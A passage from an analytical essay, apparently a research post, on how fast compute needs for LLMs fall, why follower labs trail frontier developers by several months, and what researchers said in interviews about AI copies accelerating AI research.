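| Ho's 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 6x (1x to 50x) |
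| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | Later models that reached a similar capability with less compute | 10x (2x to 400x) |
| MIRI | The least compute used to reach a score, by any means, 2023 to 2025 | 16x (median) to 60x (weighted average) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly 3x to 4x. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive and another is based on the price of using models rather than the cost of training them, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

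Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. It suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and another large part from scaling up a few designs that save more compute in larger runs. Followers can't easily get either gain from a paper, because leading companies spend billions of dollars on data they don't publish, and designs that work best at scale are less useful to a company with fewer chips.

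### Working out the lag

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and the same recipe on the day the leader releases a model. The follower can match that model once the compute needed has fallen tenfold. If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, this takes:

time in years = ln(10) ÷ ln(r)

| Yearly fall in compute | Time to close a tenfold gap | Gap that closes in 7 months | Gap that closes in 4 months |
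|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 1.9-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 16x | 0.83 years | 5.0-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 60x | 0.56 years | 10.9-fold | 3.9-fold |

Measured lags are mostly shorter than these times. A seven-month lag would require compute needs to fall tenfold in seven months, or about 52x a year, which is near the top of the published estimates. A four-month lag, Epoch AI's average for early 2026, would require them to fall 1,000x a year.

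A general rate of 1,000x a year is not credible. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the rate held, anyone could have matched GPT-5 a year later with about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. One of the assumptions behind the calculation must be wrong.

The assumption of a tenfold gap in the training run itself seems roughly right. Two pairs of models in Epoch AI's data support it. DeepSeek's R1-0528 came out 93 days after Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored 142.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against Claude's 142.0. It was trained with 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth as much compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 173 days after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, however, and Epoch AI has no compute estimates for most of the leading models released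 since.

The assumption that the two companies start with equal recipes on release day fails most clearly. DeepSeek had finished R1's base model before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so most of its savings came before the 93 days began, and dividing them by the lag gives a meaningless rate. Ho and colleagues warn of the same mistake with GPT-5, which followed Grok 4 by a month and used about a fifth of the compute. Treating that fivefold drop as a monthly rate would imply a 244-million-fold improvement over a year.

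A second flaw is that the leaders' compute also grows. The tenfold gap is between two companies at the same date, but the follower has to match a model that the leader trained some time ago with less compute than it has now. The scale in *A Rosetta Stone* allows for this. Tenfold compute is worth 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 units of capability. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year, through better recipes and more compute together. A follower whose recipe was always as good as the leader's would therefore trail by:

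0.39 ÷ 0.55 = 0.70 years, or 8.4 months

The values of k for the three Llama generations give a range of 6 to 10 months. If the compute gap were twentyfold, as the accounts of MiniMax and Zhipu suggest, the central estimate would be 11 months. A shortage of compute is thus large enough to account for more than the entire measured lag.

The same arithmetic converts the measured lag into an equivalent shortage of compute. Four months of frontier progress equals 0.18 units, or a threefold difference in compute. Followers with a tenth of the compute perform as if they had a third, so they make up a factor of about three in some other way. That is about the gain Epoch AI expects from distillation, but several other causes would produce the same number.

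Tuning to public benchmarks could distort the measured gap if followers do it more than leaders. Ho and colleagues found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report than on others, equivalent to two to three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, and it covered all developers, so it does not show that followers tune more than leaders.

### Is compute the largest factor?

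The sum supports Epoch AI's conclusion, though a gap in recipes could produce the same lag as a gap in chips. Epoch AI also notes that the compute and capability gaps have both stayed fairly steady, but calls this reading debatable. It compared the compute of individual training runs because it has little data on total compute budgets.

Those training runs are also evidence that compute alone does not explain the gap. Between R1-0528 in May 2025 and Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, the best open models gained six points on the index and the best closed models gained about seven, while the open models' estimated training compute rose by less than half. The open models kept pace almost entirely through better recipes, distillation or reinforcement learning, which the compute estimates mostly leave out.

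Compute also doesn't predict the order among rich companies. Meta and Amazon have both trailed developers with far fewer chips, and xAI seems to have needed several times more compute than OpenAI for a similar score. Compute seems to determine roughly how close to the frontier a well-run company can get, while know-how determines whether it gets that close. Their effects are hard to separate over time because investors give more money for chips to companies that already have good models.

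The leaders' faster spending may provide a better test of how much compute matters. According to Epoch AI's list of recent findings, *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its estimated compute bill for all of 2025. Its spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. If the compute gap widened from tenfold to thirtyfold, the calculation above would put followers 12 or 13 months behind instead of eight. If they stayed four months behind, compute would matter less than Epoch AI thinks, unless distillation had improved enough to make up the difference.

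### What researchers say about experiments

Researchers at the leading companies know how far a shortage of compute limits their own work. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of such companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had gained "30 AI-powered copies of each person", each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which would multiply the company's mental labour by 900. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate compute.

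The interviewers then asked how long it would take to make 3, 10 or 30 years of normal progress. Some interviewees chose other periods.

| Researcher | Normal time | Time with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

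Most of the five said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already backed up waiting for chips.

Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The wording may also have influenced the answers. Before the first question, the interviewer expressed curiosity about "the bottlenecks that might still arise", which invites people to look for one. The scripted follow-up questions about how the copies could get around each bottleneck pushed the other way. One interviewee was glad that others had named compute, because the alternative "just sounds terrifying", so wishful thinking may have affected the answers. The interviews also took place before reasoning models and capable coding agents existed.

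The scenario gives the company copies of its own staff, who already know its code and its past failures. The answers are therefore estimates of what limits an organisation that has all the know-how it needs. They do not show how well an outsider with equally capable agents would do, because the outsider would have to acquire that know-how with fewer chips.

How much the outsider would suffer depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones, and the five interviewees disagreed widely about this. One thought experiments would go 5% faster if the copies ran them at smaller scales wherever possible, and another thought they would go ten times faster. Some techniques work only in large models. One interviewee gave the example of training on human feedback, which may not improve GPT-2 even though it works with GPT-3. If most important discoveries work only in large models, a follower's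 agents would have to wait for chips or for a leader to publish.

Another interviewee expected the copies to log every experiment, including why they ran it and what they learned. A leading lab with such a log would have a written record of much of what its rivals use their experiment compute to find out.
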